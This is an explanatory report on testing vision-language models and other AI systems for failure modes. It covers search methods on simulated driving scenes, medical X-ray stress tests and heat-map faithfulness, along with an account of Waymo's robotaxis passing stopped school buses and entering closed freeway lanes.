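Each search was limited to 1,000 model calls, enough to test 200 combinations with five images each. The table compares random search, beam search and the Gaussian process (GP) on driving scenes. The first three numeric columns show the percentage of tested combinations that passed the threshold. For the last three, the model was tested on 20 new images of each of the ten worst combinations from each search, and the columns show the percentage of these images on which it failed.

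| Model | Passed, random | Passed, beam | Passed, GP | New images, random | New images, beam | New images, GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 3.5 | 15.5 | 18.5 | 82.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 1.0 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 56.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium | 1.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 48.5 | 78.0 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | 1.5 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 51.0 | 74.0 | 94.0 |
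| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0 | 24.0 | 27.0 | 72.5 | 94.5 | 98.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0 | 48.0 | 60.5 | 88.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.0 | 41.0 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 99.5 | 100 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 27.5 | 42.0 | 52.5 | 80.0 | 100 | 100 |

For Gemini and Sonnet, the GP search found 5 to 16 times as many failure modes as random search. For the other three models it found less than twice as many, because they did badly almost everywhere. Haiku failed on 45% of the images in the random search. A bus stop or a red light alone was enough to put it over the failure threshold, so a list of combinations adds little to the diagnosis of such a model.

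More reasoning halved the share of failure modes that the GP search found for Gemini, from 18.5% to 9.0%. But even with high reasoning effort, Gemini failed on 94% of new images of its ten worst combinations.

There are fewer separate faults than failure modes, because some failure modes overlap. The five worst combinations that the GP search listed for Gemini with medium reasoning all include far debris in the simulator's second town. One has only those two conditions, and the other four add a junction, a green light, near debris or clear weather.

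### Why five images are not enough

A combination can pass the threshold by luck. If its true failure rate is 30%, the chance of three or more failures in five images is

10 · 0.3³ · 0.7² + 5 · 0.3⁴ · 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

Among 200 such combinations, about 33 would look like failure modes, although none has a true failure rate near 60%. Conversely, a combination with a true rate of exactly 60% falls below the threshold about 32% of the time.

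As with slice discovery, picking the highest failure rates favours combinations that scored high by chance, so the 20 new images are better evidence. If a combination's true failure rate is 30%, the model has about a 0.5% chance of failing on 12 or more of them. If a model fails on all 20, the true failure rate is unlikely to be below about 86%. The driving results in the table are therefore strong evidence that the worst combinations found by the guided searches cause consistent failures in these simulated scenes.

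The comparison with random search on new images is less fair. For Gemini with medium reasoning, random search found only three combinations that reached the threshold, so the other seven of its ten "worst" did not.

With a fixed budget, using more images per combination from the start means testing fewer combinations. When Chaudhary and colleagues doubled the sample to ten images per combination and kept the budget at 1,000 calls, the share of driving combinations that passed fell from 10.5% to 4.5% for the GP search. Part of the drop occurred because fewer combinations passed by chance. The search also tested half as many combinations, so it had less opportunity to home in on those that make models fail.

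Retesting on new images revealed a larger problem in a second experiment, which used an image generator instead of a simulator to produce scenes of household hazards such as spilled water and exposed sockets. About 8% of the combinations that beam search tried on Sonnet passed the threshold, but Sonnet failed on only 2% of new images of the ten worst. Luck can't explain this gap, since a combination with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about once in 10,000 tries. The GP search's ten worst combinations had a 75% failure rate on new images, even though the two searches' published top-five lists share four combinations. Something other than the named concepts must have differed between these tests.

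### Recognised hazards and wrong actions

The researchers added true-or-false statements to the driving question, for example that a cyclist is directly ahead, to find out whether models missed the hazards or saw them but chose the wrong action. Gemini with medium reasoning correctly judged 98% of the statements about a large container just ahead, but still chose the wrong action in 27% of tests on combinations that included it. Haiku also recognised most concepts, yet failed at least 80% of the tests for most of them.

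Some failures began with perception. Gemini was right about approaching a junction only 21% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually answered that there was no junction.

These recognition rates may overstate how often the models notice objects unprompted, because a statement that names an object can help a model notice it. A model that recognises a container may also still misjudge its distance, which determines whether the car should stop or slow down. Examining a model's internals could help show whether it had registered the hazard when it was only choosing an action.

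Two concepts can also affect the failure rate differently together than separately. If they caused failures independently at rates *F*(*A*) and *F*(*B*), the rate for both together would be *F*(*A*) + *F*(*B*) − *F*(*A*)*F*(*B*). Gemini's failure rate was 17% for combinations with a traffic cone and 27% for those with the near container, so the formula predicts about 40% for both. The actual rate was 5.7%, or two failures in 35 images. For a far barrier under a cloudy sky, the actual rate was higher than predicted, at 65% compared with 49%.

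The evidence for the cone and the container is stronger. The formula tends to overestimate the failure rate because it counts failures unrelated to either concept twice, but 5.7% is also well below the rate for each concept separately. A second conspicuous object may make the model less likely to keep driving, as Chaudhary and colleagues suggest for similar pairs. The barrier result comes from 20 images, and the model failed on 13 of them. If the true failure rate were 49%, 13 or more failures would still occur about 12% of the time.

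### Failures that transfer between models

The ten worst combinations that the GP search found for Gemini with medium reasoning also made other models fail more often. Failure rates rose from 17% on random scenes to 76% on images of these combinations for Sonnet, from 27% to 86% for Qwen, from 38% to 84% for GLM and from 45% to 88% for Haiku. A developer could therefore search one model and use the results as a first test for others, which takes much less work than searching each model from scratch.

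Transfer may mean that the models share a weakness, but a flaw in the test would also affect all of them. The prompt's options do not clearly cover a barrier across the lane 20 metres ahead, which is in the car's path but not within a few metres. The rules require the car to slow down, so a model that chooses an emergency stop fails. Far barriers and far debris appear in many of the worst combinations, so some of these failures may result from the prompt's wording.

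The simulator may also contribute to the failures. CARLA's second town, which has its own roads, buildings and look, ranked among the five most failure-prone concepts for every model in that analysis. The town exists only in the simulator, and it is impossible to tell from its name which of its features causes the errors.

The researchers checked the driving answers by simulating collisions, not by asking people to judge the images. Two of them reviewed 200 of the household images, on which the model had made 21 errors. Eleven of those errors were doubtful, because the reviewers attributed four to pictures that did not show the intended scene and found the "correct" answer debatable in seven more.

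### A search without a list of concepts

Revelio can only find failures that its 30 concepts can describe. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used no such list. It used reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, to teach one VLM to ask questions that another VLM answers incorrectly. The questions were about 1,000 everyday photographs, and a third, larger model judged the questions and answers.

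The reward for a question is

*R* = *a* · (*d*₁ + *d*₂) · *V* · (1 − *K*) − *b* · (1 − *V*)

*V* is 1 if the question is clear and answerable from the image, and 0 otherwise. *K* is 1 if the tested model answers correctly, so the reward is positive only when a valid question gets a wrong answer. *d*₁ is high when the question differs in meaning from earlier successful questions about the same image. *d*₂ is high when the question's opening words are rare, falling from 1 for a new opening to 0.1 for one used nine times before. The constants *a* and *b* set the size of the reward and of the penalty for invalid questions.

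The two diversity terms serve the same purpose as the similarity penalty in Revelio. Without them, the tested model got 67% of valid questions wrong instead of 48%, but the questioner kept reusing a few formats, such as "How many", and its questions covered 108 skills instead of 126. The failure rate was 32% with an untrained questioner and 40% with the best method that didn't use reinforcement learning.

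Some weaknesses persisted in larger models. With the same small questioner, a 3-billion-parameter model failed on 58% of questions about reading signs, and an 8-billion-parameter model failed on 50%. The failure rate for questions about fine differences between objects fell much further, from 58% to 12%.

This freedom makes the results harder to interpret. Language models sort the questions into skills afterwards, and a label such as "traffic sign recognition" does not specify when the model fails. The questions also grow more convoluted during training. One asks for the traffic light to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign, which tests reading comprehension as well as vision. There is also no rule for the correct answer. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to grade the final results, and people agreed with its grades on the answers 75% of the time. Revelio's narrower search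 is more useful to a driving company that needs to know when a car is unsafe.

### From still images to moving and real cars

Revelio tests general VLMs on single images, while a driving system keeps receiving new ones. At 15 mph, a car takes two to four seconds to reach a far obstacle, so a model that wrongly keeps driving has time to correct itself. But a series of small errors can cause a crash even if no single decision looks dangerous.

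*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures in models that continuously control a simulated car. In one case, a model that was unsure which way to steer turned slightly left in every frame and never turned far enough to avoid an oncoming car. The program looks for moments when the model relies on irrelevant parts of the image, is uncertain or changes its steering abruptly. A VLM describes what went wrong, and a language model then plans new scenes that provoke the same fault.

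Retraining four driving models on these scenes raised their average success rates from 22–37% to 86–93%, compared with 58–70% for the better of two rival methods. But the test combined scenes from all three methods, so each method had an advantage on scenes that resembled its own training data.

A search can also find errors caused by quirks of the rendering. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) checked for this with VLMs that monitor the inside of a car. Its genetic search recombines and alters the scenes that caused the most errors, for example by unfastening a seat belt or moving a suitcase. One BMW prototype got at least one detail wrong in 67% of the scenes from this search, compared with 37% of random scenes.

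The team then rebuilt 53 scenes in a real car, with three people as drivers and a doll as the baby. For 89% of details, the second BMW prototype was either right in both the simulated and real versions or wrong in both. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because most details are easy. A model that was right about 90% of details in each version, with unrelated errors, would already reach 82%. The share of simulated failures that recurred in the real car would be more informative. Some failures probably came from the rendering, such as a black seat belt that was hard to see against a black shirt.

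### Similar tests in medical imaging

Medical researchers usually edit real images with a generative model instead of building scenes. *RadEdit* (2023) tested COVID-19 detectors on 2,774 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, edited to remove the signs of the disease. The edited images kept incidental features of the dataset that supplied the positive cases, such as its left and right markers, so a detector that relied on those features would wrongly report COVID-19. *RoentMod* (2025) also modifies chest X-rays to expose shortcuts.

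General image editors can now make such changes. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026), researchers used Google's Nano Banana to add a small calcified granuloma, a kind of scar, to normal chest X-rays. A model that distinguished pneumonia from normal lungs then did worse, most likely because it gave the edited images higher pneumonia scores. The researchers edited only normal images, so the model may have reacted partly to traces of the editing.

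An edited image is useful only if it predicts what happens with real patients. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether edited X-rays do. Its generative model encodes an X-ray, changes the recorded scanner type or sex, and decodes it while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. The study measured how much each classifier's performance changed on these counterfactual images and on real images from the other scanner type or sex.

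For scanners, the two changes had a correlation of 0.93 across 18 pneumonia classifiers, compared with 0.30 for the best simple alteration, sharpening the image. The correlation is so high partly because it pools two scanner changes, one that lowered performance and one that raised it. The method ranked the classifiers less well, with a rank correlation of 0.49. In mammography, it predicted the direction of the change in 96% of cases but underestimated its size. Training the generative model also requires images from the new scanner, but not their diagnoses.

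Stammel and colleagues chose the attributes in advance, so their method can't discover an unexpected combination. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) leaves part of this choice to an AI agent. The agent learned that clinics would use a melanoma classifier on smartphone photographs, and predicted that poor lighting and framing would cause problems. On photographs from outside sources with such flaws, the classifier's AUC fell by more than 15%. Those photographs differed from the training images in several ways at once, so it's unclear which difference caused the drop.

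*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) comes closer to an adaptive search, but it tests language models. Its agents change their strategy after each safe answer and stop when they get an unsafe one or run out of attempts. This finds individual failures efficiently, but identifying a failure mode in Revelio's sense requires repeated tests under the same conditions.

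## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

Starting in September 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Drivers in the US must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is extended. Researchers can test for this kind of failure in a simulator by creating the situation, but on public roads it appears as separate incidents in different places, and someone has to notice what they have in common.

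### How the pattern came to light

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The car came from a side street on the bus's right, crossed in front of the bus near children getting off, and turned left past the extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, and NHTSA considered other incidents likely, according to its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

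Many of the other known incidents happened in Austin, Texas. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo, NHTSA official Topka (2025) noted that by 24 November the city's school district had documented 19 illegal passes and asked the company to stop driving at the times when children travel to and from school. In one case, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted by Government Technology. Waymo declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

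Waymo had meanwhile found the pattern in its own data. Its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The police issued no citation, and Waymo found the event through routine monitoring. In October its engineers investigated why cars were passing buses more often, found a fault and wrote a fix. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

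On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars. The recall concerned software that Waymo had already replaced, so no car had to go back to a workshop. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

### The defect that Waymo described

Waymo designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to the filing, a car would correctly stop or slow for a school bus, but the software would then calculate that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then move out of the way while the school bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

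Waymo traced the failure to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The rule about priority vehicles already existed before that release. After the correction, the rule no longer outranks the requirement to stay stopped for a school bus.

If this account is right, the cars were already yielding to the bus, so a simple failure to detect it doesn't explain these passes. The failure also requires the software to have classified the car as being in the way, which no photograph of the scene would show. Searching the camera images for shared features could turn up stopped school buses, but might not reveal what separated the failures from the stops that went well.

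Waymo's published design combines sensor fusion, a VLM, a decoder that generates the path and a final check on that path. Waymo named none of these parts in the recall filing and left the field for the cause of the defect blank, so readers cannot tell which part made the wrong prediction or why the final check allowed a path past an extended stop arm. Nothing in the filing connects the failure to the VLM, so it would be a mistake to cite the case as evidence about VLMs.

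The filing states that the software "reasoned" that it should proceed. This is Waymo's description after the event, and it may not refer to the kind of written reasoning that some driving models produce.

### Passes after the correction

Austin reported five more passes in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some may have involved cars that didn't have the update yet, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. The delay can't explain a pass on 1 December, which appears in a news report copied by the AI Incident Database, or two more in January 2026.

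The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, described one of the January passes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

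The Atlanta car apparently had a different problem. Waymo said the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, according to *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus* (O'Kane, 2025). Cars therefore passed stopped buses for at least three reported reasons: a hidden signal, a badly ranked rule and a wrong answer from a person. Re-ranking the rule would not have corrected the other two. The NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause for the January pass, and it is unclear whether the car sent its question because the software was uncertain about the lights or because it always sends one.

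In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to review whether the earlier recall had solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The public version of NHTSA's document conceals the total number of incidents, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes. Public schools in Atlanta had recorded six violations by the time the query opened. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

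The later passes show that the correction did not remove every cause, but it may still have had an effect. The installation ended about eight weeks after the first known event, and roughly 35 school weeks followed before NHTSA opened its query. Even if the number of passes per week had fallen by three quarters, slightly more than half of all passes would still have come after the correction. Waymo's fleet also grew during that time, which would have led to more encounters with buses.

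### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar problem with freeway construction. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one.

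Wilkins (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but a few days later three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A spokesperson cited three cars that had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had been available, including those outside California (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses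 all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported that the freeway recall still had no final fix in late November. California will keep its restriction until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

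The summer recall resembles the one for school buses: in both, a reasonable aim took precedence over a more important one. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. This wording leaves open whether a car failed to detect the closure or detected it and took the wrong action, a distinction that Drive-P2D and Revelio try to test. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) is more specific about another Waymo recall, in which a car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping.

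In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving before it had identified the root causes of the problem there, but it kept its cars running near Austin's schools at the times the district had asked it to avoid. A company that knows in which situations its system fails can avoid them without knowing why it fails, much as a hospital can stop using a model on images from one scanner.

Phil Koopman, an automated vehicle safety specialist, makes this criticism more strongly in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He accuses Waymo of choosing to keep putting children in avoidable danger after its cars had passed stopped school buses dozens of times and at least two corrections had failed. Waymo has responded to concerns about school buses by saying that its cars perform better around them than human drivers do.

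### Why the average crash rate can still be low

In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This result is compatible with a systematic failure near school buses, partly because passing a bus illegally without hitting anyone is not counted as an injury crash. The 12 citations in the December 2025 recall would not change the 82% figure.

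Even if some passes did cause injuries, the average could hide them. In an invented example, let the average human rate of injury crashes per mile be 1. Suppose that Waymo's rate is 0.16 on 99.9% of its miles and 20 on the other 0.1%, which it drives near stopped school buses. Its overall rate is then

0.999 × 0.16 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.18

This overall rate is 82% below the human average, even though the cars in this example are 20 times as dangerous near school buses as an average driver is on an average mile. Making the cars safer on the other 99.9% of miles would lower the overall rate further without making them safer at bus stops.

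The two figures are also useful for different decisions. A city assessing whether robotaxis will reduce injuries overall needs the average, ideally from someone other than the company that runs them, while a school district needs to know how the cars behave around its buses. The crash analysis ends in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the freeway entries of October and November.

Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, as the five other vehicles in Austin did. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed rates for human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the filing does not include those rates. Waymo's cars may well have passed buses less often than people do. But one software release can give thousands of cars the same fault within weeks, whereas mistakes by human drivers are spread over many people with different habits. Because the cars share software, Waymo can also correct them all quickly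 once it has found the right cause.

### What incident reports can show about cause

Calculating Waymo's failure rate requires dividing the number of incidents by the number of times its cars encountered a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had done so (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Waymo has publicly given only a rough figure of thousands of school-bus encounters a week, in a January statement quoted by Education Week (2026).

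The 12 citations fall within about seven weeks. If Waymo's cars had 2,000 encounters a week in that period, about one in 1,200 led to a citation. Waymo did not define an encounter, however, and if only a tenth of them involved a bus that had stopped with its signals on, about one in 120 of those led to a citation. Both rates are far below the 60% threshold in Revelio's simulated search, though a regulator would reasonably choose a much lower threshold for a rule that protects children.

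The numerator, the number of illegal passes, is also uncertain. Austin counted 20 by early December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Waymo's figure of 12 includes only citations that the company linked to one fault, and the police do not issue a citation for every pass. The bus in the NTSB's account had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. A district without such cameras could have just as many illegal passes and report none, so Austin's large number does not show that Waymo's cars drive worse there. News coverage can also raise the count, because people start looking for incidents they would have ignored before.

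Waymo's evidence about the cause is stronger than a list of incidents because it could compare the cars' behaviour before and after the August release. The rule about priority vehicles already existed, but Waymo observed the failure only after that release. However, the release became widespread in mid-September, soon after the school year began, when the cars would have met more school buses anyway. A higher failure rate per encounter would rule out the increase in encounters as the explanation, but Waymo has not published such a rate.

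Waymo's correction combined a change to the priority rule with other improvements to how its cars behave around school buses. If the cars then passed stopped buses less often, that would not show which change was responsible.

For each incident, NHTSA asked Waymo for better evidence: video alongside the car's planned path and its predictions of how other road users would move, and a short explanation of the decision. Such records could show whether the software had predicted that the bus was about to move, but they may never become public. In a separate investigation, into a car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, the public copy of Waymo's reply includes NHTSA's questions but not the answers.

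Waymo could use the original recordings to replay an encounter with a stopped school bus in simulation, changing only the priority rule. If the car then remained stopped, but drove on when the old rule was restored, the old rule would be a cause of that pass. Waymo reported "successful validation" of its correction before installing it, but the filing does not describe the tests.

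## Heat maps on chest X-rays, tested on models and on clinicians

Outsiders cannot see what Waymo's software calculated before a car passed a school bus, but software that reads X-rays often shows a heat map meant to mark the parts of the image that influenced its result. A radiologist may trust a diagnosis more if the map highlights a shadow in the lung, and may reject it if the map highlights a text label. Both reactions are sensible only if the map is accurate, and for them to help patients, clinicians must also be able to tell a good map from a bad one.

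### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM is one of the most common ways to make a heat map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced it for convolutional neural networks, the type of image classifier used in most models for reading X-rays in the following years. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of small grids called channels. Each channel responds to some visual pattern, and each of its cells corresponds to one area of the image.

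Let *A*ᵏᵢⱼ be the value of channel *k* in row *i* and column *j*, and let *y* be the network's score for a diagnosis. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

*Z* is the number of cells in the grid. The gradient ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ measures how quickly the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly, and αₖ is the average over all cells. A positive weight means that the channel supports the diagnosis. The value of the heat map in each cell is then

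*L*ᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *A*ᵏᵢⱼ)

Taking the maximum with zero removes the cells that count against the diagnosis.

Suppose a tiny network has two channels and a grid of four cells, and the average gradients are α₁ = 0.2 and α₂ = −0.1.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
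| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map would be brightest at the top left and half as bright at the bottom left. The software then enlarges it to the size of the X-ray. Many common classifiers reduce an image 224 pixels wide to a grid of seven by seven cells, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. The software blends the colours between cells, and the smooth result looks more precise than it is.

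The gradient also measures only the effect of very small changes to the image. If a network's score for a diagnosis is already so high that a little more evidence makes no difference, the gradient can be close to zero for a feature that mattered a lot.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups announced programs that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used heat maps to help show that such detectors relied on features unrelated to the disease. They also found that the detectors failed on X-rays from new hospitals.

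The fault came from how researchers had collected the data. If the X-rays of COVID-19 patients come from one set of hospitals and the other X-rays from another, a network can get most answers right by recognising the source. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* reports that DeGrave and colleagues found cues including the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, other annotations, and the borders of the image. A heat map with bright spots on these cues gave viewers reason to be suspicious, because none of them is in the lungs.

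DeGrave and colleagues used generative adversarial networks as well as heat maps, as *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* notes. Such a network can learn to alter an X-ray from one group so that it would pass for one from the other. If it changes the side marker in doing so, the markers differ between the groups.

The two methods make up for each other's weaknesses. A generated image shows how the groups differ, but the detector might not use that difference. A heat map shows which areas affect the detector's score, but not which features in those areas it uses. When both methods point to the side marker and the detector also performs poorly at a new hospital, a shortcut is by far the most likely explanation.

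The study also warns that testing on data from elsewhere isn't enough to rule out shortcuts. Another dataset may have the same flaw if its sick and healthy patients also came from different places, and a detector that relies on the flaw will then pass the test. Here the explanations could reveal a shortcut that an accuracy figure would miss, partly because the cues were visible and in places where lung disease can't occur.

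### Scrambling the network to test the map

A heat map can look reasonable even if it depends little on the network it is meant to explain. A program that only traced the edges in an X-ray would highlight the ribs, the heart and the outline of the lungs, and many viewers would find the result convincing.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed testing a heat map by replacing the trained network's weights with random numbers and making the map again. If the map stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned. They randomized the weights either layer by layer until none of the training was left, or in a single layer while keeping the others trained.

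Their smallest example is the function *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, for which the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂). If the weights are 3 and 0.1, a gradient-based explanation marks the first input as important. If they are 0.2 and 2, it marks the second. The explanation changes with the function, as it should, whereas an edge tracer would produce the same picture for both sets of weights.

A companion check is to train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. That network can only memorise the labels, since they no longer relate to the images, so its heat maps should differ clearly from those of the network trained on the correct labels.

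The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, do not depend on the network's weights or its training data. Ordinary Grad-CAM passed the 2018 check. Guided Grad-CAM combines it with guided backpropagation to produce finer detail, so a user who chose Guided Grad-CAM for its detail would have got a less informative picture.

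Passing is a minimum requirement. It shows that a map depends on the network in some way, but the map may still mark the wrong areas.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heat maps with areas that radiologists had outlined. They tested seven methods on ten findings and had other radiologists mark the same X-rays as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the most accurate method, but all seven did worse than the benchmark radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest short on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from its coarse grid. Its maps were more accurate when the classifier was more confident.

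Agreement with radiologists measures how plausible a map is. It says little about faithfulness unless researchers know that the model used the outlined area.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tried to establish this first. They worked with six open VLMs and three X-ray collections in which experts had drawn boxes around findings, and they asked each model whether a finding was present. A question had to pass three steps to stay in the test:

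1. The model answers correctly.
2. The image editor RadEdit removes the finding from inside the box, and the model changes its answer.
3. The editor alters the image outside the box, and the model keeps its answer.

For the remaining questions, the area in the box demonstrably affected the answer. The researchers then measured how well 11 existing methods located that area. Their main measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the marked region and the expert's box, divided by the total area the two cover. If the box covers 20 cells of a grid and the method marks 40 cells, 16 of them inside the box, the IoU is 16/44, or 36%. The method finds 80% of the box, but 60% of what it marks is outside the box.

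The table shows the average IoU in percent for some of the methods when the models answered without written reasoning. MedFocus is the researchers' own method.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

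Gradient-weighted attention beat Grad-CAM on two of the three collections, but only by marking areas so large that they almost always contained the entire box. Only 8% to 39% of the marked area was inside the box. A radiologist would learn very little from such a map, so IoU alone can make a method look better than it is when the boxes are large.

The scores also depend on how bright a cell must be to count when a heat map is converted to boxes. When Xiong and colleagues tuned this threshold for three of the methods, the IoU rose by 5 to 13 points, to about 25% or 26%, compared with an average of 38% for MedFocus. Even a perfect map might not reach 100%, since the model may have used only part of what the expert enclosed.

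MedFocus finds 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart. Instead of using gradients, it blacks out each region, or certain groups of regions, and measures how much the probability of the model's original answer falls. If blacking out the heart lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 0.4, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.5. MedFocus names the region with the largest drop, or marks the whole image if no ratio is below 0.75. This works well for questions known to depend on the anatomy. But a side marker isn't among the 11 regions, so MedFocus could not have identified it as the cue the COVID-19 detectors relied on.

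Only 2.3% of questions passed the three-step filter for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 4.9% for Lingshu-7B, a medical model built from it. The models answered some of the excluded questions incorrectly, and in others the editor may not have removed the finding completely. In the rest, the model answered correctly, but the test did not detect any reliance on the marked area. The study does not show how well the heat maps work in these last cases, where a doctor would most need a warning.

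### The right region and the wrong feature

A heat map that highlights exactly the right part of the lung does not show that the model recognised the disease, because Grad-CAM adds up the weighted values of all the channels in each cell. Suppose one channel responds to the edge of a collapsed lung and another responds to plastic tubes, and both have a weight of 0.2. A cell where either channel has the value 3 and the other has the value 0 gets a heat of 0.6, so the map does not show which channel was active.

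This matters for pneumothorax because doctors insert the chest drain on the same side as the collapsed lung. A heat map would show a bright patch on that side whether the detector found the air or the tube. In the COVID-19 case, the shortcuts were easier to spot because they lay outside the lungs.

A counterfactual X-ray, edited to remove the tube but keep the trapped air, could distinguish between the two explanations. The heat map shows where to make the edit.

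### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The people who examined the COVID-19 detectors could recognise a highlighted side marker. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the user of an explanation does not know which shortcut to look for. They added artificial cues to training images to produce models that verifiably relied on a known shortcut, then measured whether explanations revealed it.

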